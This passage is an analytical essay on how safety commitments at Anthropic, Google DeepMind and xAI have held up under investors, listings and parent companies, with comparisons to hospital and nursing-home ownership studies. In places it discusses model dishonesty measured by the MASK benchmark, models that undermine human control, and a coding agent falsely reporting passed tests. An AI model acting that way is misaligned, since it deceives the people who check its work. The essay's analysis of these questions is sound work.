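Suppose the board holds back a finished model for six months because of a safety problem, giving up $10 billion in sales, and every outside shareholder wants the model released. The directors are legally allowed to do this because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The investors can't remove the trust's four directors, and they can't remove the other three without the founders. Even if the founders joined the investors and replaced those three, the trust's directors would still win by four votes to three.

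The investors could still sell their shares. If that cut the price by a fifth from its first-day close, Anthropic would lose about $350 billion of market value. Founders and employees would lose money too, and Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money or give staff the same pay. OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023 either, but its staff forced the board to give way. Anthropic's investors can't overrule its board, but they can make a delay expensive for the founders and staff, who may be able to overrule it.

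### When the founders want to proceed

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees, unlike the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, would have no direct power to stop it. They would have to act through the directors, who would need to hear about the release in time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to leave such a decision to the board.

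If the question reaches the board and the trust's four directors agree, they can block the release and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The trust can replace any of its directors who refuse to act. But in early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie, so with three directors on each side, Amodei would have decided the dispute. Unless the listing changed that rule, the trust needs all four seats filled to be sure of a majority.

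The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the planned employee shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Employees hired for their concern about safety might well side with the trustees, particularly if the trustees published their evidence, but employees with most of their savings in Anthropic stock might not. The trust doesn't appear to have publicly opposed the founders before, so there is no past public dispute to judge by.

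The structure should therefore slow drift that comes from shareholders wanting more profit, but it does much less about drift that comes from the founders' own belief that Anthropic must stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

### The listing and its pressures

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold 980 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $83 each. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the sale as the largest IPO in history. It raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for the previous record holder, SpaceX, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended the day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

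Anthropic's share price has already moved a great deal, falling from $111.50 in the first public trade to below $83 within about a week. An employee with 50,000 shares would have seen their value fall from about $5.6 million to less than $4.2 million. Nobody has shown that this has affected anyone's judgment about safety.

The filing also gave outsiders details of Anthropic's finances and voting rules that the company had previously kept private. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and has $131 billion in hand. These spending commitments, which Anthropic made before it listed, probably put more commercial pressure on the company than public shareholders can. A long pause would stop much of the revenue growth Anthropic needs to pay for its chips.

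Other effects are still predictions. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the pressure for profits will test the company's founding commitment. Investors can also sue a listed company if its disclosures mislead them. Fear of such lawsuits should discourage empty boasts about safety, but it could also make the company's published accounts of risk more guarded.

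The charitable pledges may strengthen the founders' interest in a high share price. A founder who has promised most of his shares to malaria research may care about their price even more than one who wants the money for himself, and with a clearer conscience. The founders' 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A new fund with 5% of the company's shares, staff pledges and matching gifts from the company could add up to another $156 billion. If the share price then fell by a tenth, these causes would lose about $27 billion.

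### The Pentagon's demand

The best evidence that Anthropic can withstand pressure is its dispute with the US Department of Defense. In 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused two: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

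Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Hegseth carried out his threat under two laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

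The contract was small for a company with billions in revenue. The designation was far more dangerous because it could drive away any customer that also worked for the military. Anthropic told a court that it might lose billions of dollars in sales that year, but it probably lost much less. Claude rose to the top of the app charts after the refusal, and on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

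But Amodei couldn't have known any of this in February, so he should be judged by the loss he had reason to expect. Anthropic could also have signed on the usual excuse that refusing would change nothing because OpenAI was ready to take the work.

The case is less relevant to whether Anthropic would give up its place in the AI race. Anthropic had to turn down a customer but could keep building better models, and it dropped its pause commitment in the same week. Its leaders evidently held firm on how governments may use Claude while loosening the rule on when to stop developing it. This should reassure people who fear AI-assisted tyranny more than those who fear losing control of AI.

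### The delay of November 2026

The announcements of 30 November are more directly relevant to the race. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it began. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

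Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei argues that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and these steps are his most concrete examples so far.

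They also go further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic was delaying a training run on its own. OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year followed incidents, so Anthropic's unprompted delay is somewhat better evidence of care.

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though his group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because other research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, so the delayed run will start from a better position.

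The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's group estimates that it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

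Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic will do on its own. The gap gives a rough idea of how cautious he thinks the company can be while its rivals are free to hurry.

Still, these estimates measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it could reduce the risk a good deal without postponing anything. The delay could also set Anthropic back far more than it slows the field. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

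Some readers doubted that the company was giving up much. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage to a forum under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a staff member would probably expose a fake delay. A third said that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead.

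Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little about why they rose, but the rise is at least a counterexample to the prediction that public shareholders would make every act of restraint painful.

### The statement against the company

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

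The signers include the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. They disagree about what should happen instead. Nate Soares runs an institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon is a leading advocate of speeding AI up. Some have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who cofounded xAI and now runs another AI company. Because the signers' views and interests vary so much, the list is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic's reputation, but weak evidence for any one view of what the company should do.

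The charge of racing is largely correct, and Anthropic's plan to automate AI research supports it, though Anthropic would answer with the argument for entry. Anthropic did weaken its safety pledges, but the word "quietly" is mostly wrong, since the company announced its biggest change and explained it at length. The lobbying charge is harder to assess. A developer with large safety teams can meet strict rules more cheaply than a small rival can, so a rule may serve both the public and Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which a company seeking only weak rules would not ask for.

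Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply. Amodei's essay, published twelve days after the statement, defends the company's general strategy and describes the new delays. But the decision to postpone training must have come earlier if the run was due to start in November.

### From one sacrifice to the next

A sacrifice is informative only if a developer that had drifted would be unlikely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic is as careful as it was at its founding, and that the chance of a delay like November's is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Seeing the delay should then raise the observer's confidence to about 88%. But a company that had drifted might also delay if it expected good publicity, a higher share price and little lost ground. If the chance of that were 40% rather than 10%, the observer's confidence should rise only to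 65%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters so much how much Anthropic gave up by delaying.

By this standard, the Pentagon refusal is the stronger evidence of character, because the threatened loss was large and the government had announced it in advance. The November delay more closely resembles the decision that the argument for entry depends on, but it probably involved a smaller loss.

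Even good evidence that Anthropic is careful today doesn't show what it will do when the stakes are highest. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post trusted Amodei not to fake a pause now, because he would lose a lot of trust for very little gain, but was less sure about the last few months before superintelligence. A developer that planned to abandon caution at that point would have good reason to behave well until then, and so would one that sincerely meant to stay careful but later persuaded itself that winning was the safest course.

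Having postponed one training run probably makes it somewhat easier for a company to postpone another. It has learned how to explain a delay to investors and what to do with the idle weeks, and its staff know that the leaders can be serious about it. But the leaders who began this delay will also decide when it ends. Outsiders will learn more in January if Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standard it was waiting to meet, and if the outside evaluators it has begun working with confirm that it met the standard before training resumed.

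## Google DeepMind and xAI: safety terms under a larger owner

DeepMind and xAI each became part of a much larger company, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold stakes to outsiders but remained separate. A rich parent company can pay for research without waiting for customers or new investors. But its managers can drop promises that the smaller company made, and usually nobody outside has the right to stop them.

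### The terms of DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the century's greatest danger.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported, citing The Information, that the deal included an ethics board for AI. Hassabis later said in interviews that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

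The founders got these terms while they could still refuse to sell. Neither side published the contract, and Google never named the members of the ethics board. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a separate agreement gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. On paper, that power was broader than the one OpenAI's nonprofit kept in 2025, but only DeepMind, which Google now owned, could have sued Google for breaking the agreement.

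DeepMind had also repeatedly promised never to share data from Streams, an app for nurses and doctors in British hospitals, with Google. In November 2018 DeepMind's founders announced that Google would take over the app, and MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* suggested that DeepMind was weakening its commitment. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. That may well have been true, but the promise to keep data from Google meant much less once Google ran the app.

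DeepMind's leaders spent several years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. One proposal was a nonprofit-like structure, because the founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google reportedly objected that it had invested too much to accept this. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

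DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Alphabet's funding meant DeepMind didn't have to look for investors, but it also made leaving very hard.

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Google DeepMind said the combined staff used Google's computing power to create research breakthroughs and "transformative" products. The merger ended any realistic prospect of independence for DeepMind, but it gave Hassabis authority over nearly all of Google's frontier research. The next month, he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who trusted him more than they trusted the typical Google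 executive could reasonably have seen his new authority as a gain for safety.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training, so the pledge was already narrower than the ban Hassabis had described.

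*Time* reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google replied that it was complying with its principles. On 4 February 2025, it removed the list of forbidden uses from those principles.

In a blog post explaining the decision, Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, wrote that AI had become a general technology used by billions of people, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. Several of Google's rivals had already loosened their limits on military work.

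Google's 2025 principles replaced the 2018 list of prohibited uses with promises of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These promises cover less than the old pledge did. For example, the 2025 principles don't rule out a missile guidance system that is lawful under the rules of war, which the 2018 principles did.

The spread of AI since 2018 was new, and it is a fair reason to rewrite principles drafted for a narrower technology. International competition was much less new, since China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. A person can favour arming democracies and still be very careful about losing control of AI, so deleting the weapons ban is better evidence of how long a promise lasts inside Google than of how carefully Google tests its models. Hassabis had obtained the original ban when he sold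 his company to Google, and eleven years later, as a Google executive, he was explaining why the company no longer ruled out weapons.

### Four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its safety framework in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could make a model severely dangerous without extra safeguards. The table compares the framework's four versions.

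| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Rivals' conduct | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google "would put on hold" release or development, or add other measures | No provision | Levels for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The response "may involve" a hold | Google's adoption of the rules "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones | Models that deliberately undermine human control |
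| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold | Weak safeguards on comparable models can help make Google's own release acceptable | Harmful manipulation, and large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a hold | As in 3.0 | Earlier thresholds, stronger security and firmer rules on misalignment |

Google DeepMind's commitments were fairly weak from the start. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company could respond to a warning by running more precise tests instead of pausing, as long as no model crossed a critical level without safeguards. A critic complained at the time, in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, that it lacked firm commitments. Google therefore had less room to weaken its commitments than Anthropic did.

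Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) lists conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable, and Google writes that its process will reliably prevent the release of models that fail them. The framework no longer describes what Google would do with a dangerous model that is still in training, after the wording had already weakened from "would" to "may". The safeguards against misuse apply only to external release. For further development, the framework requires only that the model's weights be secure enough, and Google can meet this requirement by matching the security of comparable models elsewhere.

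The rule on rivals first appeared in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). In the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", which is much the same reasoning as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitor clauses. This reasoning makes sense for theft, since thieves may be able to steal an equally capable model from another developer. But it is a poor reason to relax precautions against a misaligned model, which could do damage from inside Google's data centres whatever other developers do.

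Google appears to accept part of this distinction. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it counts rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to release a model that could be misused, but not to release one that can speed up or automate AI research. Even for these models, it may settle for the same security as other companies.

Version 3.0 also made it easier for Google to justify lower security by pointing to rivals' models. Previously, Google could recommend lower security for a model if similar, widely available models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Now similar public models need only have weaker security. Public models include those whose weights anyone can download, so a capable open-weight model could lower the standard a long way. OpenAI's competitor clause requires the company to announce when it lowers its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the rival's, while Google's framework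 has no equivalent duty to announce.

Google also removed several numbers. In 2024 it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. By version 2.0 it promised only to test regularly. The first threshold for dangerous help with AI research was a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress. Google tightened this to roughly a doubling of AI progress, then replaced it with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A vaguer threshold can be more honest when nobody can measure the speed-up well, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

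Google has also added commitments. It began covering manipulation five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. Its treatment of misalignment has been less consistent. Version 2.0 prescribed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning once the model could evade basic oversight, but Version 3.0 described this measure as only illustrative. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company must periodically assess the risk from such a model, including from high-risk use inside Google, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. Google also deleted the words "for example" from its conditions for accepting risk. Those words had left room for unstated grounds.

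In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomed most of these changes, especially the earlier thresholds and the stronger protection against insiders. The reviewer was less happy with the new governance section, which doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The previous year's version, archived by AGORA as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), named bodies that might approve the company's response to a warning, including DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to an "appropriate governance function" and name no internal board, although DeepMind's founders once wanted an independent ethics board. The reviewer also noted that the 2026 document refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind".

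Google now looks for a wider range of dangers but has weakened its promises about what it will do when it finds one. The wider range suggests that Google has learned more about risk, though that doesn't explain why it dropped its promise to hold back a model.

### Late reports on new models

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and made it free to use within days. It published the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, on 16 April. The card was short, and the technology site TechCrunch reported that experts complained it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework.

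In August, 60 members of the British parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, where companies promised to be open about how they applied their safety frameworks. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. In the spring, it had explained the delay by saying the release was experimental.

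The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so it is debatable whether Google formally breached it. The 22-day delay also doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. But calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous to the public. If the label allows a company to publish the report later, a company trying to catch a rival can use it to delay reporting.

A similar dispute followed on 12 February 2026, when Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required a new risk assessment after a material increase in performance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published one. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google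 first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. It later said it had also run further tests and found the model safe to launch.

A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this model since the upgrade. Google may have tested it properly, since its second answer describes additional tests, but the public had no report on them for a week.

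Version 3.1 of the framework, published two months later, made such decisions easier to defend. A large improvement no longer requires a full new assessment unless Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. This can save pointless work on harmless upgrades, and Google may run shorter tests to help it decide. But the rules now require the full tests only after Google has judged that a model might be newly dangerous.

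### xAI's founding and its two mergers

Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth about the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. This theory of AI safety committed the company to very little. It is also doubtful, since scientists can find laboratory animals interesting and still harm them.

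Musk registered xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission. xAI did not announce the change. The status had imposed a weaker form of the obligation that Musk wanted a court to impose on OpenAI. Losing it probably changed little in practice, because hardly anyone outside a benefit corporation can enforce its public purpose.

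xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI had reportedly been spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned. SpaceX had income from launches and satellite internet, and it later sold shares to the public.

There is little evidence about xAI's safety practice, and most of it is unfavourable. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card six weeks later. In February 2026 *The Verge* quoted an unnamed former employee who called safety a "dead org" at xAI. One anonymous remark proves little, but xAI's own documents show how it treated its clearest safety rule.

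### The honesty threshold

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised an update within three months but took six, publishing the finished *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August.

In that document, xAI (2025) set an unusually precise limit. It would accept the risk of deploying a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK was below 50%. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question, which shows what it takes to be true, with its answer under pressure to lie. For instance, a model might acknowledge a product recall when asked plainly, but deny it when instructed to act as the manufacturer's publicist. xAI counts an answer as dishonest if the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

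This limit is very generous. A model could lie on 499 of 1,000 test questions and pass. Questions on which the model has no consistent belief stay in the total but can't count as lies. If it had consistent beliefs on only 800 questions, it could lie on 62% of those and still pass.

Six days after publishing the rule, xAI reported a dishonesty rate above the rule's limit for its new coding model. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the rate as 71.9% but doesn't mention the limit. xAI released the model anyway. The company said the result raised no serious concern because the model was for programming and wasn't expected to be widely used as a general assistant.

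The framework made no exception for coding models. The same model card acknowledges that people could use the model for general conversation, and gives this as the reason for running most of the standard tests on it. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with a model that acts on its own than with one that only talks. A coding agent that falsely reports that its work passed the tests can mislead the person who is supposed to check it.

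xAI had some better arguments available. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous ability the company measured. xAI also ran the honesty test without the software that the model normally works in, so the result may not predict how it behaves when programming. And the framework's last section allowed for cases in which a release's expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. If xAI had relied on that provision openly and listed the benefits, it could have claimed to be following its policy. Instead, it found a reason why the score didn't matter.

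Other Grok models have scored close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for that model, but 63% when it answers without reasoning first. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. She calls this an honesty rate but evidently means dishonesty, since she places it just below the limit. xAI may have made its models slightly more honest because of the limit, or it may have set the limit near the rates its better models already had.

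The limit might not have prevented a catastrophe even if xAI had obeyed it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post from September 2025, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could fail the test because it readily plays a lying publicist, without plotting against its developers, and a model that is plotting might pass. The episode is more useful as evidence of how xAI treats rules that are inconvenient to follow.

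In December 2025, xAI kept the same limit in a version written to comply with California's new law (xAI, 2025). From January 2026, the company could be fined for breaking its own published rule, but by no more than $1 million per violation.

The limit lasted six more months. On 30 June, after the merger with SpaceX, xAI (2026) published a new framework with no numerical limit on dishonesty. It also dropped a second limit, that models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are "acceptable". It mentions tiers of risk but doesn't publish them, though it may describe them to regulators.

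The new text is stricter in places. It applies the test of acceptable risk to development as well as release, adds manipulation to the listed dangers, and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. In 2025 xAI relied on its models' basic refusals to guard against cyberattacks, on the ground that the models were less capable than human professionals. It now acknowledges that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help, and describes filters and monitoring against this.

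These parts look like learning, helped along by European rules that the document cites. The removal of the honesty limit is harder to explain that way. If xAI had concluded that MASK was a poor test, it could have set a limit on a better one, and it had promised additional thresholds in both 2025 versions. The main effect of removing the limit is that outsiders can no longer catch the company exceeding it.

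But there is little sign that xAI was ever especially careful, so "drift" probably doesn't describe the company as a whole. Its founder warned about AI for years, and supporters may have taken his warnings as a promise about how his company would behave.

### What the parent pays for and what it controls

Google's funding meant that DeepMind didn't face pressure from investors for nine years. The laboratory could spend heavily on work with no obvious product, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and publish the results for free. Alphabet can also afford to delay releases. If holding back a model for three months cost $2 billion, the loss would be about 0.6% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, but a fifth of the revenue of a developer that took in $10 billion.

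Yet Google, which didn't need outside money to survive, weakened its promise to hold back dangerous models much as Anthropic did. This suggests that lack of cash isn't the only cause of drift. Chatbots threatened Google's search business, so its managers had a strong reason to hurry.

The merger with SpaceX let xAI draw on a larger company's resources instead of repeatedly asking investors for money. xAI lost less independence than DeepMind did, because Musk already controlled xAI and also controls SpaceX. He could order a long pause more easily than Hassabis could have at Google, where Alphabet's leaders make the final decision. But this also means that xAI's caution depends almost entirely on Musk's judgment, because xAI has no trust like Anthropic's or committee like OpenAI's that could overrule him.

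DeepMind's founders tried to arrange outside control before they sold. Their terms might have lasted longer if Google had published them and given an outside party, such as a charity, the right to enforce them in court. Google might have refused to buy on those terms, or paid less. But the founders had far more power to insist on them in January 2014, when they sold, than at any time afterwards.

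## What happens to missions when hospitals, lenders and other firms turn to profit

Four AI developers are too few to show how often new owners or new money change an organisation's conduct. Hundreds of hospitals, nursing homes and small lenders have changed owners or legal form, and researchers can compare patients' deaths and borrowers' loans before and after the change. Like AI developers, these organisations often serve people who can't easily judge the quality of what they get.

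### Why a ban on paying out profits can earn trust

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the classic explanation of why nonprofits exist. A family that pays for a confused relative's nursing home can't see how often the staff check on him at night, whereas anyone who buys a lawnmower soon finds out whether it works. If a for-profit owner saves $60,000 a year by dismissing a night nurse, the family keeps paying the same price and the owner keeps the money.

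The director of a nonprofit nursing home could dismiss the same nurse, but would have to spend the $60,000 inside the organisation because nobody may take out the surplus as profit. The director therefore has less reason to cheat, and people who can't judge quality have some reason to prefer the nonprofit home. Hansmann applied the same argument to donors, who pay for help to strangers and rarely see whether it arrives.

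The ban removes one motive for cutting quality, but managers can still want high salaries, prestige or a bigger organisation. A nonprofit AI laboratory could race to be first for the prestige. A profit cap like OpenAI's former one does even less, because until investors reach the cap they gain from every saving, as in an ordinary company. Hansmann's argument also concerns buyers and donors who might be cheated, whereas a chatbot's user may be satisfied with a model that puts other people in danger.

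### Hospitals that became for-profit

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, expected hospitals that became for-profit to cut what patients can't observe and keep spending on pleasant rooms and good food. They followed older Americans through 73,503 hospital admissions between 1984 and 1995. In those years, 133 of the 3,645 hospitals changed from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership.

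The researchers compared each hospital with its own earlier record and adjusted for how ill its patients were. One to two years after a hospital converted to for-profit status, a patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was about 9 percentage points higher than it had been five or more years before. From the third year on, the risk was back to its earlier level. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no such rise.

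Staffing fell most when deaths were highest, then partly recovered. Picone and colleagues suggest that new managers cut too deeply to raise profits, saw the results and relented. Shen (2003), in *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions*, also found that among hospitals that changed ownership, those that became for-profit cut staff the most.

The small sample weakens this finding. The published figures imply only about 200 admissions in the crucial period, one to two years after a conversion, so the effect amounts to roughly 18 extra deaths. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 17 percentage points. Deaths within one month and within six months also rose, but by too little to rule out chance. When the researchers instead compared hospitals within the same area, the rise was larger and some of it lasted.

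Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found no such harm in 2014, when they studied 237 more recent conversions. They matched these hospitals with others of similar size, teaching status and location (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. The researchers could not link conversion to any change in death rates, the quality of care or the share of poor or minority patients. Jha concluded that profit status is "a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

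This study covered more conversions, but only patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. It also had no reliable measure of charity care, so a hospital could have begun turning away uninsured patients without affecting the results.

The two studies may disagree because conditions had changed. Hospital Compare, a national programme for monitoring hospital quality, did not exist when the earlier conversions took place, and groups campaigning for safer care had less influence. If closer monitoring made the difference, owners may cut quality mainly when few people are checking it. This explanation is plausible but untested. However, Medicare had already published hospitals' death rates for part of the earlier period, and the earlier study recorded few deaths, so chance could have affected its result.

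New owners can also improve care. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) compared 125 German hospitals that changed hands with 821 that did not. Over the next three years, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.24 percentage points at the acquired hospitals relative to the others, from a base of about 13%. The acquired hospitals became more likely to have a laboratory for opening blocked arteries. These laboratories are expensive, and a struggling hospital can't raise its prices to pay for one because Germany fixes what hospitals may charge.

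The German study covers every kind of ownership change, and 41% of the acquired hospitals were already for-profit, so it is better evidence about access to capital than about the profit motive. The buyers may also have picked the hospitals most likely to improve.

### Private equity in nursing homes

Private-equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied what happened when such firms bought 1,674 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Their data cover 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for short stays, typically to recover after a hospital procedure.

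The researchers found that private-equity ownership raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by 11%, or between one and two extra deaths for every hundred patients. A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes shows a rise of only about 2%, but the homes had begun admitting healthier patients after the purchase, which hid part of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers compared patients by how close they lived to a home owned by private equity. Patients usually go to a nearby home, and this distance has little to do with how ill they are.

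The new owners cut hours per patient by 3% for nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care. They employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical parts of treatment, and the sickest patients seem to have fared no worse. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, who depend more on the assistants. The homes' official quality ratings also fell, but earlier research suggests that families hardly respond to these ratings.

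All the nursing homes in the sample were for-profit before the purchase, so the study measures the effect of replacing profit-seeking owners with owners whose interest in profit is stronger and more urgent, not the effect of losing a charitable mission. This is closer to an AI company taking on more demanding investors than to a nonprofit becoming a for-profit. Gupta and colleagues add that they could only partly correct for how buyers choose homes, and that some patients seem to have benefited slightly.

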